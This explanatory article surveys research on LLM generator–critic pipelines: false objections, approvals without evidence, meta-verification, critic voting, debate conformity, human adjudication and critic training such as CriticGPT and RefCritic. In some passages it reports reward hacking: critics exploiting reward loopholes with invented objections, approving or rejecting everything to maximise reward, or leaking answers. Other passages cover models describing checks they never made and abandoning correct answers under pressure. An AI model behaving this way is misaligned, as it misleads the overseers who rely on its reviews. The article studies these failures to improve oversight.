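Incorrect code can pass its tests, so when a generator answers an objection by saying that all the tests pass, the reply counts only if one of those tests covers the case in the objection. The wrong Django patches that the Claude 5.5 models reviewed, for example, had all passed the benchmark's ordinary tests.

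Some real faults are hard to reproduce. A race condition, for example, is a fault that depends on the order in which two simultaneous operations run. Suppose a shop has one lamp left and two customers order it at the same moment. Both orders read the stock as 1, both go through, and the shop has sold a lamp it doesn't have. If this happens on average once in 1,000 attempts, a test that makes 1,000 attempts still has a 37% chance of missing the fault. The critic would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching it.

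A critic that reports a race condition, such as one that lets a shop sell the same item twice, shouldn't have to reproduce it by chance. It can write out the sequence of steps that leads to the double sale, and a programmer can check whether anything in the code prevents that sequence. Often someone can then build a test that pauses the first purchase at the critical moment and lets the second one through, so the fault appears every time.

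Poor design is even harder to demonstrate, because the program may work perfectly today. The critic can at least describe a likely change and count the edits it would require. For example, it might say, "The tax rate appears in nine places, so whoever updates it has to find all nine." Anyone can verify that count with a search and use it to judge whether a rewrite is justified this week.

When a critic can describe a plausible fault but can't demonstrate it, it is better to record the objection as an unconfirmed risk than to discard it or send it to the generator as an established error. The record should include the sequence of events that would cause harm and the observation that would confirm the fault or rule it out. How much work the risk deserves depends on the possible harm. A possible double payment justifies building a test for it before release, even if nobody has ever seen one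 happen, while a possible flicker on a settings page can wait until a user reports it.

### Approval needs evidence too

A critic's approval needs evidence just as its objections do, because an approval is also a claim, and often a weaker one. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write Blocksworld plans and check them itself. It approved 92 of its 100 final plans, but only 54 of those 92 were valid. That is 59% of the approved plans, compared with 55% of all 100, so an approval gave almost no information about whether a plan was valid.

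(GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, but this doesn't mean that it missed 84% of errors. The loop kept going until GPT-4 approved a plan, so the bad plans that it caught along the way dropped out of the count. In the 2024 experiments, it accepted about 19% of the invalid Blocksworld plans that it saw.)

A useful approval comes with a record of what the critic checked. For a program, the record should identify the version, the tests the critic ran and their results, and the evidence for each requirement. For a report, it should list the claims that the critic compared with their sources. In both cases, it should also list what the critic did not check. "I compared the 40 figures in the main text with their sources but not the 12 in the appendix" is far more informative than a bare approval, and the next reviewer can use it to decide where to start. If the generator changes the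 work afterwards, the record applies only to the earlier version.

A language model can also describe checks it never made. The pipeline should therefore save the tools' output, such as the test log or the pages the critic opened, and not just the critic's summary.

The record has to contain checks that could have gone badly. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. A question that merely asks for clarification counts for nothing. One of their examples is a conference organiser who has to decide whether a schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet $J$ requirements and violates at least one, a requirement picked at random will expose the problem with a probability of at least $1/J$. After $k$ such checks, the chance that all of them miss it is at most

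$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{J}\right)^k$$

If one of 50 requirements has a conflict, 14 random checks will miss it about 75% of the time. If 10 have conflicts, 14 checks will miss them all only about 4% of the time. Spot checks that find nothing are therefore good evidence that the work doesn't have many errors, but poor evidence that it has none. The organiser could rule out even a single conflict by checking all 50 requirements once.

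Because the protocol rejects work after one failed check, each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting good work by mistake. A pipeline could reduce these mistakes by repeating a failed check before acting on the result, which adds little work because most checks pass.

No theorem guarantees anything about a critic whose chance of passing a false claim is unknown, and it is unknown for nearly every language model. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model defended its answers to difficult exam questions and another challenged them. Answers that the second model accepted without a revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. A team that wants to rely on a critic's approval has to measure how accurate approved answers are, compared with the rest, for its own pair.

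## Who should decide when generator and critic disagree?

Suppose the critic objects that the shop's `average` function crashes on an empty basket, and the generator replies that the program stops before it reaches that call. The pipeline needs some way to decide which of them to act on. Without one, the critic's objection usually prevails, because the loop runs until the critic approves.

Whoever or whatever settles an objection is the adjudicator. The candidates differ in what they cost and how they go wrong:

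| Who decides | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The critic | Nothing beyond the review | Every false objection becomes an order |
| The generator, which may refuse with reasons | A written reply to each objection | A stubborn generator keeps real errors, and a compliant one never refuses |
| A third model | At least one more request per objection | It may share the critic's mistake |
| Several critics, by vote | A full review from each | Shared mistakes win the vote |
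| A test | Someone has to build it | It settles only what it covers |
| A person | Scarce and often expert time | People tire, and a confident objection can sway them |

A sound test is the best choice where one exists. In *Maestro* (2026), a system for writing machine-checked proofs, an agent's claim that a statement is false counts only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of that claim. Otherwise the system reports the claim as unverified. Most reports, designs and ordinary-language proofs have no such test, so the pipeline has to use one or a combination of the other options.

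### When the critic's word is final

In Baba and Chudziak's *CAF-Gen* (2026), one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro turned 402 annotated essays into formal maps of their arguments, and a second copy reviewed the maps. The reviewer sent back any map in which it found an error or warning, for up to five rounds. It accepted 34.6% of the first drafts and 91.3% of the maps by the end.

Baba and Chudziak take this rise as evidence that the loop is necessary. But the generator had been meeting the demands of the same reviewer that gave the approvals, so approvals could have risen just as much if many of those demands were mistaken.

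The accepted maps kept 99.1% of the links between claims that human annotators had originally marked in the essays, but about a third of the maps' links were new. Some of the new links may be useful, since the aim was a richer map, and others may be inventions that the reviewer let through.

### The right to refuse

When a generator refuses an objection, it needs to give a reason that someone else can check. "The checkout code stops on an empty basket before it calls `average`" is a good reply, because anyone can confirm it by reading the checkout code. "This is fine as it is" gives no reason, so it is no better than an objection without evidence.

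The reply also has to go to someone other than the generator or the original critic. If the generator makes the final decision, it can keep a real error, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes did, and if the critic does, it can simply repeat its objection.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, give the generator another way to respond. When it disagrees with an objection, their instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage so that the critic won't misunderstand it again. They compare this to peer review, where authors often clarify a paper after a referee has misread it. For `average`, a comment saying that callers never pass an empty list would prevent the misunderstanding without changing what the program does. But the text grows with every misunderstanding, and a proof that answers every imaginable objection is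 tiring to read.

### Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang had a single model play both generator and critic, without web search, code or other tools:

1. The model writes a proof. Its instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request and nearly always used them all on the first draft, so this step gives it more room to think.
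3. Acting as verifier, it checks the proof step by step and writes a bug report. It may not fix anything.
4. Optionally, it reviews the bug report and deletes any objection that is mistaken.
5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes verification five times out of five, and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

The bug report separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error is a step that breaks the argument, such as concluding from $A > B$ and $C > D$ that $A - C > B - D$. (With $A = 5$, $B = 4$, $C = 3$ and $D = 0$, this would mean $2 > 4$.) A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks support, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed.

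When the verifier finds a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on it but still checks the independent parts. When it finds a gap, it treats the step as true and keeps checking, so it can still find a fatal mistake later. The distinction also shows whether the generator has to replace a step or only support it.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. (The paper gives this as about 85.7%, but five sixths is 83.3%.) MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had earlier let each model pick the best of 32 attempts per problem, and the models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. MathArena later ran the pipeline with Gemini on a contest for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

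It's hard to tell how much of this success came from deleting false objections, because Huang and Yang didn't measure how often the verifier was right or isolate the effect of the review step. The extra reasoning, the repeated attempts and the bug reports could each explain part of the gain. Huang and Yang's impression from long use is that the verifier seldom misses a critical error, and that a step it flags as a critical error nearly always needs some revision, even if that label is too strong. The verifier also reports gaps that mathematicians wouldn't count as gaps.

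The review step could matter because false objections add up over repeated passes, just as they do over several critics. If the verifier misses a certain error half the time, five independent passes will all miss it only 3% of the time. But if each pass has a 10% chance of raising a false objection, a correct proof has only a 59% chance of five clean passes. Deleting half of the false objections before they count would raise that chance to 77%. The passes aren't really independent, since the same model reads the same proof each time, so the protection against missed errors is weaker than 3% suggests.

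### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

Huang and Yang got a model to review objections by prompting it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one to do it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues first trained a verifier to read a proof, list its problems and give a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. With $s'$ for the verifier's score and $s$ for the score from a mathematical expert, the reward for each answer was

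$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ checks only that the answer has the right layout.

This reward has a loophole that lets the verifier earn full reward for a false objection. Suppose a proof by induction never establishes its starting case, so the expert gives it 0. If the verifier misses this, reports a division by zero that isn't there, and also gives 0, it still earns the full reward. The loophole applies to flawed proofs, because a verifier that invents a serious problem in a perfect proof would normally give a lower score than the expert and so earn a lower reward.

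To close it, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's written analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade then multiplies the reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The grades are multiplied, so if the meta-verifier gives the invented division by zero a grade of 0, the verifier's whole reward is 0, even though its score was right. If the grades were added, the verifier would still get some reward for a score that was right by luck.

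After this training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality grades, and the training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ones. Some of the rise may therefore reflect training to this grader's criteria, and experts might have found a smaller improvement.

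*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a better reference point, expert annotations of the proof being reviewed. Its meta-verifier, a model, compares a critic's report with those annotations to check whether the critic found the first fatal error and whether it raised any false ones. *CAPE* (2025) uses meta-verification as a filter, keeping only the issues that a second model scores above a threshold. It claims that this cut invented issues from 19% to 4%, but that figure also depends on how accurately someone judged which issues were invented.

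Shao and colleagues then used the two models to label new proofs without people:

- The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times.
- For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes $m$ separate checks. The analysis is valid if most of them confirm it.
- If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes its label.
- If no check upholds a problem in any analysis, the label is 1.
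- Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the data.

Suppose, for illustration, that $n = 8$, $m = 5$ and $k = 2$, and that six analyses find nothing wrong while two give the proof 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both of those two, the label is 0 despite the six favourable analyses. If it confirms neither, the label is 1. If it confirms only one, the case is unresolved. A minority of analyses can therefore set the label to 0, but only if the meta-verifier confirms their objections.

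In the last two rounds of training, these labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

### Is a reported problem easier to check than to find?

Meta-verification depends on the claim, which Shao and colleagues make almost in passing, that reviewing reported problems is easier than finding them. This is clearly true when the objection is a counterexample. It is less obvious when the objection is "this step doesn't follow", because the checker may have to work through the same argument as the critic.

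Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested the claim directly on research-level proofs. The open model gpt-oss-120b judged whole proofs and, separately, single reported errors with the full proof in view. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen bad item as worse than a randomly chosen good one was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for reported errors. Guessing would give 0.5.

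That comparison is a little generous, because some of the reported errors may have been crude inventions that any careful reader would dismiss. The results on whole proofs from OSVERIFY, a pipeline the researchers built around the idea, are stronger evidence. One part of OSVERIFY splits a proof into ever smaller pieces and looks for errors in each. A separate validator then judges each reported error as unreal, minor or substantial, usually 16 times. OSVERIFY rejects the proof if the validator judges any one error substantial in a large enough share of those attempts.

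These are the shares of wrong proofs that gpt-oss-120b caught when each method could reject at most 5% of the correct ones:

| Set of proofs | Vote of 16 reviews of the whole proof | OSVERIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university contest) | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify (recent contests) | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 35.9% | 58.0% |

Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used for testing, which inflates the results in both columns. OSVERIFY also did better on the research-level proofs when both methods had the same computing budget.

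A validator can still uphold a false objection. When OSVERIFY was not allowed to reject any correct Putnam proof, it caught none of the incorrect ones, apparently because at least one correct proof had drawn an objection that the validator upheld almost every time. After training on examples of real and invented errors, it caught 85.8% of the incorrect proofs under the same rule.

People seem to find checking easier too. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues had 32 graduates answer school maths questions, critique pairs of answers, or critique pairs of critiques. Accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. The later groups had more material to work with, so the researchers also compared the stages at equal total effort by taking votes among the earlier answers and critiques. Accuracy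 then rose only from 82% to 87% to 91%. On an English reading test, critiques of critiques did no better than a vote among critiques (both about 61%).

The claim is reasonably well supported for specific objections to mathematical proofs, but less so for the vague objections that critics often make.

### Do more critics help?

A majority vote among critics may be an easy way to reduce false objections. Suppose three critics each wrongly object to 20% of correct items. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will object to a correct item only 10.4% of the time.

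Now suppose that half of those mistakes have a common cause, such as an ambiguous phrase in the task. On 10% of correct items, every critic objects. On the rest, each objects independently one time in nine, so that each still has a false-objection rate of 20%. These are the shares of correct items that the majority rejects:

| Critics | Independent mistakes | Half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
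| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.05% |

Eleven critics cost almost four times as much as three, and their error rate still can't fall below 10%, because voting can't remove a mistake that every critic makes.

A standard formula, which *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) applies to panels of model judges, converts $k$ critics into an equivalent number of independent ones. With $\bar\phi$ for the average correlation between their errors, it is

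$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

In the example, $\bar\phi$ is about 0.44, so the eleven critics provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Real panels do little better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an equivalent of about 2.2 for its nine judges, and almost no benefit from using more than five. The judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared answers, so critics that write objections might share more or fewer mistakes.

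A different rule lets any single critic reject the work. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that the hard part of checking a proof is noticing the error, which may happen in only one review out of several. A majority vote would overrule that review, and in their tests voting made almost no difference.

In one experiment, GPT-5-mini checked 1,000 olympiad proofs, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces, and rejected a proof at the first objection. It caught 81.6% of flawed proofs, compared with about 66% for a single review (calculated from the reported combined score), but it also rejected 15.0% of correct proofs, up from 8.3%. If 90% of the proofs were correct, the share of rejections that were justified would fall from about 47% to 38%.

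Those false-objection rates depend on the benchmark's labels, however, and some labels were wrong. The researchers read a sample of the rejections that the benchmark had counted as false:

| Critic | Real critical error | Minor problem | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

A lone objection from a strong critic often deserves attention even when other reviews found nothing, but applying the same rule to the small Qwen model would let through many nonsensical objections.

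Adding critics helps most when the pipeline uses them to find different problems and then judges each problem on its evidence. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), a Google system for long proofs, takes this approach. Several reviewers check each candidate proof for counterexamples, circular reasoning and other flaws. Another model merges the candidates with their critiques, and may repair a flaw or record a conflict as unresolved. The system passes serious objections to the next stage along with the proof, instead of losing them in a vote.

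A pipeline can also save money by running a more expensive check only when the critics disagree. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* describes a system that runs a logic solver only if its five models split 3–2. The solver can't catch a mistake that all five models share, because it doesn't run when they agree.

### The same model or a different one?

The usual remedy for mistakes that a generator and critic share is to use a critic from another model family. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built *QED*, an open-source system for proving research-level theorems, and at first used the same model as generator and critic, in separate requests. They noticed that the critic often missed subtle flaws in proofs by its own model, and they attributed this to shared habits of reasoning. They report this as an observation and don't quantify it.

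Their later results complicate the advice, because a strict procedure may matter more than a different model. GPT-5.5 reviewed 214 proofs that GPT-5.5 had written and accepted 17, and human experts agreed with all 17. By then the review had become much stricter. The critic saw only the problem and the finished proof, compared the theorem word for word with the original question, and looked up every citation. It checked the individual steps only if the proof passed those earlier checks.

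All 17 proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted were correct, but with so few proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%. Some of the 197 proofs it rejected may also have been correct, which this result doesn't measure. GPT-5.5 accepted only 8% of the proofs it read, and a critic that strict can easily avoid approving incorrect ones.

Switching models doesn't guarantee independence either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that judges shared errors even when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. Nie and colleagues describe a recent number theory paper in which OSVERIFY found a mistake that human review and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

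A different model is not always a better judge. The small gpt-oss-20b was far less likely than Gemini to reject Gemini's correct answers, but Llama 3.2 lost accuracy when it read Mistral's solutions. A critic from a second model family is worth trying, and a team can test whether it helps by giving it and the original critic the same sample of work already known to be right or wrong.

### Debate and the pull of agreement

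In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. The debate is meant to favor the best argument, but a model with the right answer can give it up because the others disagree, leaving the group confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. They gave two small models from 2024 a question with two proposed answers and asked for a critique and a final answer. The questions were ones that the models got right some of the time, but less than 70% of the time:

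| Answers supplied | Gemma 2 9B ends up right | Qwen2.5 14B ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

Working alone on questions of this kind, Qwen answered about 22–32% correctly, depending on the subject. After reading two wrong answers, it answered about 1% correctly. Some of that drop is expected, because questions that produce two wrong answers tend to be harder, but difficulty seems unlikely to explain all of it. Qwen seems to have mostly followed whatever the two answers had in common.

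This experiment doesn't show how often a debater abandons its answer, because the models hadn't committed to one beforehand. GPT-4o's earlier results with a persuasive critic suggest that committing to an answer does little to stop a model from abandoning it, though o4-mini resisted the critic much better.

One precaution is to save each model's answer before it reads the others' answers. If three models agreed from the start, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. If two of them changed their minds during the debate, the adjudicator should look at what persuaded them. Nie and colleagues added a validator after a debate, so that an objection counted only if it passed a separate check. On the Hard2Verify proofs, with false rejections limited to 5%, this caught 84.6% of the wrong proofs, compared with 78.8% for a vote.

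### When to ask a person

Some disagreements need a person to settle them, however good the models are. For example, only whoever requested the summing function can say what `sum(-5)` should return. That person also has to settle most questions of taste, and questions about risks that the task description doesn't cover.

Other disagreements should go to a person because no automatic checks are left to settle them. In DeepSeek's labelling procedure, an objection that is neither confirmed often enough nor fully dismissed can go to an expert. A pipeline could also escalate when the critic repeats an objection after the generator has answered it, since another round is unlikely to produce anything new. When the stakes are high, as with a disputed payment rule, the decision may go to a person even if the adjudicator is fairly sure.

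The limit is how much people can read. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of items that a person has to review for each correct one found. In the notation used earlier, with $a$ for the share of items that are correct, it is

$$1 + \frac{(1-a)(1-h)}{a(1-f)}$$

Suppose one proof in ten is correct. Without a critic, an expert reads ten proofs for each correct one. At the rates measured on research-level proofs, a vote of whole-proof reviews would reduce this to about seven, and OSVERIFY would reduce it to about five. Even with OSVERIFY, four of those five proofs would still be wrong, and each may take hours to read.

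In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025), GPT-5 wrote proofs and criticised them, but a proof counted only after Lean had checked a formal version and a person had confirmed that this version stated the right theorem. Writing the formal versions took much longer than expected, partly because people had to help. When they published, Le Duc and Liberti warned readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct yet.

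People can also be the wrong judges of a critic's objections. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of methods for economic theory with AI agents, treats everything the critic reports as a lead. A person then separates the real problems from false ones, such as mismatched conventions and demands for needless generality. It describes this sorting as a point of failure that its developer didn't measure.

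A false objection can be very convincing. It may quote the right line, use the right technical terms and describe a failure that does happen in other programs. A tired reviewer who can't see at once why it is wrong may let it stand, especially if it is labelled "critical". Le Duc and Liberti worry about the same deference towards approvals. They think, though they did not measure it, that people tend to trust anything labelled "formally certified" beyond all doubt.

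Wen and colleagues found weak evidence that more AI criticism doesn't always help people. On questions too hard for most participants, reading a model's answers and a first layer of its critiques generally raised their accuracy. Adding another layer lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points in three of four comparisons but hardly changed participants' confidence. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the experiment didn't separate true critiques from false ones. OpenAI tested teams of people and models more directly in its work on CriticGPT, a critic for code.

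One way to make people harder to mislead is to limit how much argument they have to judge. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) deals with questions that are too hard for the adjudicator to answer. A critic must attach a "witness" to each claim, such as a counterexample, a failing test or two incompatible readings of the question. The claim counts only if the adjudicator can confirm it from the witness within a fixed budget. A person who can't follow a ten-page proof may still be able to check that one line contradicts another. The drawback is that a true objection fails if its witness takes too long to check.

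## How should a critic be trained and tested?

A critic learns to do whatever its training rewards. If it earns a point for every fault it reports, it can maximize its score without reading the work, by reporting as many faults as it can. It also has no need to read the work if it earns a point for agreeing with a generator that is usually right, because it can approve everything.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, produced milder versions of both problems with one small model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to criticise answers to school maths problems, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a high reward. A generator revised each answer after reading the critique, and the critic's reward depended on whether the answer was right before and after:

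| Answer before → after | Final-answer reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final-answer and improvement rewards made the critic too cautious. The generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but got little better at fixing wrong answers. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the generator fixed more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong ones.

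A rough calculation shows how a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones could score best by always approving or always objecting, depending on the reward. The generator was right on about 66% of such problems without a critic. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that objections repair 75% of wrong answers and damage 50% of right ones. On 100 answers, objecting to all of them would repair about 26 and damage 33. Under the final-answer reward, the critic would earn 58.5 points for this, compared with 66 for approving everything. Under the correction reward, it would earn 32 points, compared with 13 for approving everything, because a repair earns five times as many points as a right answer that stays right.

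The final-answer reward matches exactly what a user wants, so the reward alone doesn't explain the failure. Xi and colleagues found that, under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones but worse at judging the other kind.

### CriticGPT

Another approach is to have people compare critiques, but the raters then need to know which objections are right. OpenAI dealt with this in CriticGPT, a critic for code built on GPT-4. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

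1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in review. They check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code. They rate whether each one caught the bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall.
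3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to check against. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, at least in tests that GPT-4 graded.

On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human critics were contractors with a self-reported median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that better reviewers surely exist.

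A critique can win such a comparison and still contain false objections. Longer critiques were more likely to catch a given bug, but they also held more invented bugs and nitpicks. To control this trade-off, the researchers added a search step that generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total:

$$\text{total} = \text{reward-model score} + m \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

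A critique quotes passages and comments on what is wrong with each. Its total score is its reward-model score plus $m$ times the number of comments. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a reward-model score of 0.4. The first has the higher total when $m = 0.1$ (1.2 to 0.9), but the second does when $m = 0.3$ (1.9 to 1.6). A team can therefore raise $m$ to get more comments or lower it to get fewer without retraining the critic, though McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for their own purpose.

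They also gave contractors the model's critique as a starting point. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than critiques people wrote alone, and had fewer invented problems than the model's. But people working alone invented the fewest, so the contractors who started from the model's critique let some of its false objections through.

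In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The critic found errors that people had missed, but in the other 76% of cases its report didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. The experiment doesn't show how many of those reports were false and how many were minor.

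### Why a critic needs correct work to practise on

Most of the code in CriticGPT's training had a planted bug. "I found nothing wrong" is always a bad review of such code, so the critic gets little practice at recognising work that should pass. The search step also makes every critique quote at least one passage to comment on, even if the code is perfect. A critic trained this way would probably object too often to correct code, but McAleese and colleagues didn't measure this, and their raters did mark down invented bugs.

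For mathematical proofs there is direct evidence. *AdvancedMathBench*, published in July 2026, describes how its researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, as a critic. They measured each version on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

| Version of the critic | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 51.6% |
| Reward for a right verdict | 34.5% | 67.3% |
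| Reward for right reasons as well | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| More expert-labelled proofs, mostly flawed | 43.2% | 79.8% |
| About 1,200 correct proofs added | 18.6% | 77.0% |

Training on the mostly flawed proofs made the critic reject more proofs, both correct and flawed. Adding correct proofs cut false rejections from 43.2% to 18.6%, while detection fell by less than three percentage points. With 94 proofs, a single proof could account for a gap of two or three points, but not for the drop in false rejections.

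The added proofs were originally flawed, and models had repaired them by following experts' suggestions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 then checked the repairs, so a proof with an error that both missed could have entered the training data labelled as correct.

### Paying a critic for better revisions

A critic can give accurate verdicts and still barely help the generator. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, all with correct verdicts. On problems from AIME 2025, an American maths competition, the model's verdict accuracy rose from 52% to 81%, but the generator's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached a right verdict through flawed reasoning, and much of its advice was vague or repeated what the problem asked for.

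They then used reinforcement learning with a reward in two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda R_{\text{revision}}$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the critic judges the solution correctly and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{revision}}$ is the share of the generator's eight revisions that reach the right answer, and the critic can receive it only by rejecting a wrong solution. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much $R_{\text{revision}}$ counts.

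With $\lambda = 1$, a critic that rejects a wrong solution gets a reward of 1.75 if six of the eight revisions succeed, and 1 if none do. It gets 1 for approving a right solution and 0 for rejecting one. The training data had at most one right and one wrong solution per problem, so the critic couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained on verdicts alone for 600 steps and added the revision reward for the last 300. After one revision, the generator then scored 21.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 14.4% for a first draft. When they spent the last 300 steps on verdicts alone, it scored 19.6%. Most of the gain came from better verdicts, and the revision reward added 1.6 points. With a stronger base model, the revision stage raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered it on AIME 2024.

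Xi and colleagues used the same training order. They first rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts, then for correct final answers, with a smaller reward for verdicts. When they dropped the verdict reward and a related safeguard from the second stage, the 3B critic's verdict accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, fell from 69.9% to 61.6%.

A good revision doesn't prove that the critique was good. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested critiques on problems that a small Qwen model had failed in all four attempts. After a critique that said only that the solution was incorrect, the model produced a correct revision on 7% of the problems. With detailed critiques, it did so on 55%, so the content of a critique matters. But the model nearly always failed these problems. On problems that a generator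 usually gets right on a second try, even an empty critique will appear to work.

One way to correct for this is to have the generator also revise after being told only "this is incorrect". If six of eight revisions succeed after the full critique and five of eight succeed after the bare rejection, the critique's content should be credited with only one of the six successes. RefCritic's reward doesn't include this comparison.

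The revision reward has two other gaps. First, a critic could solve the problem itself and pass on the answer, which would earn the full reward without identifying any error. Tang and colleagues screened their early training examples for leaked answers, but the reward doesn't penalise them. Second, the critic loses the same point for a false objection whether the generator dismisses it or ruins a correct answer because of it. Finding out whether an objection is true requires checking the objection itself, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier did.

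### How to test a critic

Suppose a team wants to know whether a critic would improve the functions its generator writes. It takes 100 functions that people have checked carefully and plants one error in a copy of each. The critic reviews all 200 versions separately, and the generator revises whatever the critic rejects. These results are invented:

| | 100 faulty functions | 100 correct functions |
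|---|---|---|
| Critic rejects the function | 70 | 10 |
| Objection names the planted error | 56 | – |
| Revision repairs the function | 45 | – |
| Revision breaks the function | – | 4 |

The critic made 45 repairs and only 4 breakages, but it could still break more functions than it repairs in normal use. If 5% of the generator's functions are faulty, 1,000 of them will include 50 faulty ones and 950 correct ones. At the same rates, the loop will repair about 22 and break 38.

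The team can test the critic on equal numbers of correct and faulty functions, rather than 95% correct ones. The equal split takes fewer reviews to give usable estimates of how often the critic catches faulty functions and how often it objects to correct ones. To weight the results, the team also needs a rough estimate of the share of the generator's real output that is faulty, which it can get by checking a random sample.

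The test also needs enough correct functions. A critic that raises no false objections on 20 correct functions could still have a false-objection rate as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes about 59 correct functions with no false objections.

The test should score the critic's reasons as well as its verdicts. In the example, 14 of the 70 correct rejections didn't name the planted error. Someone should read the reasons given in those 14 before counting them as false, in case a few report other real faults.

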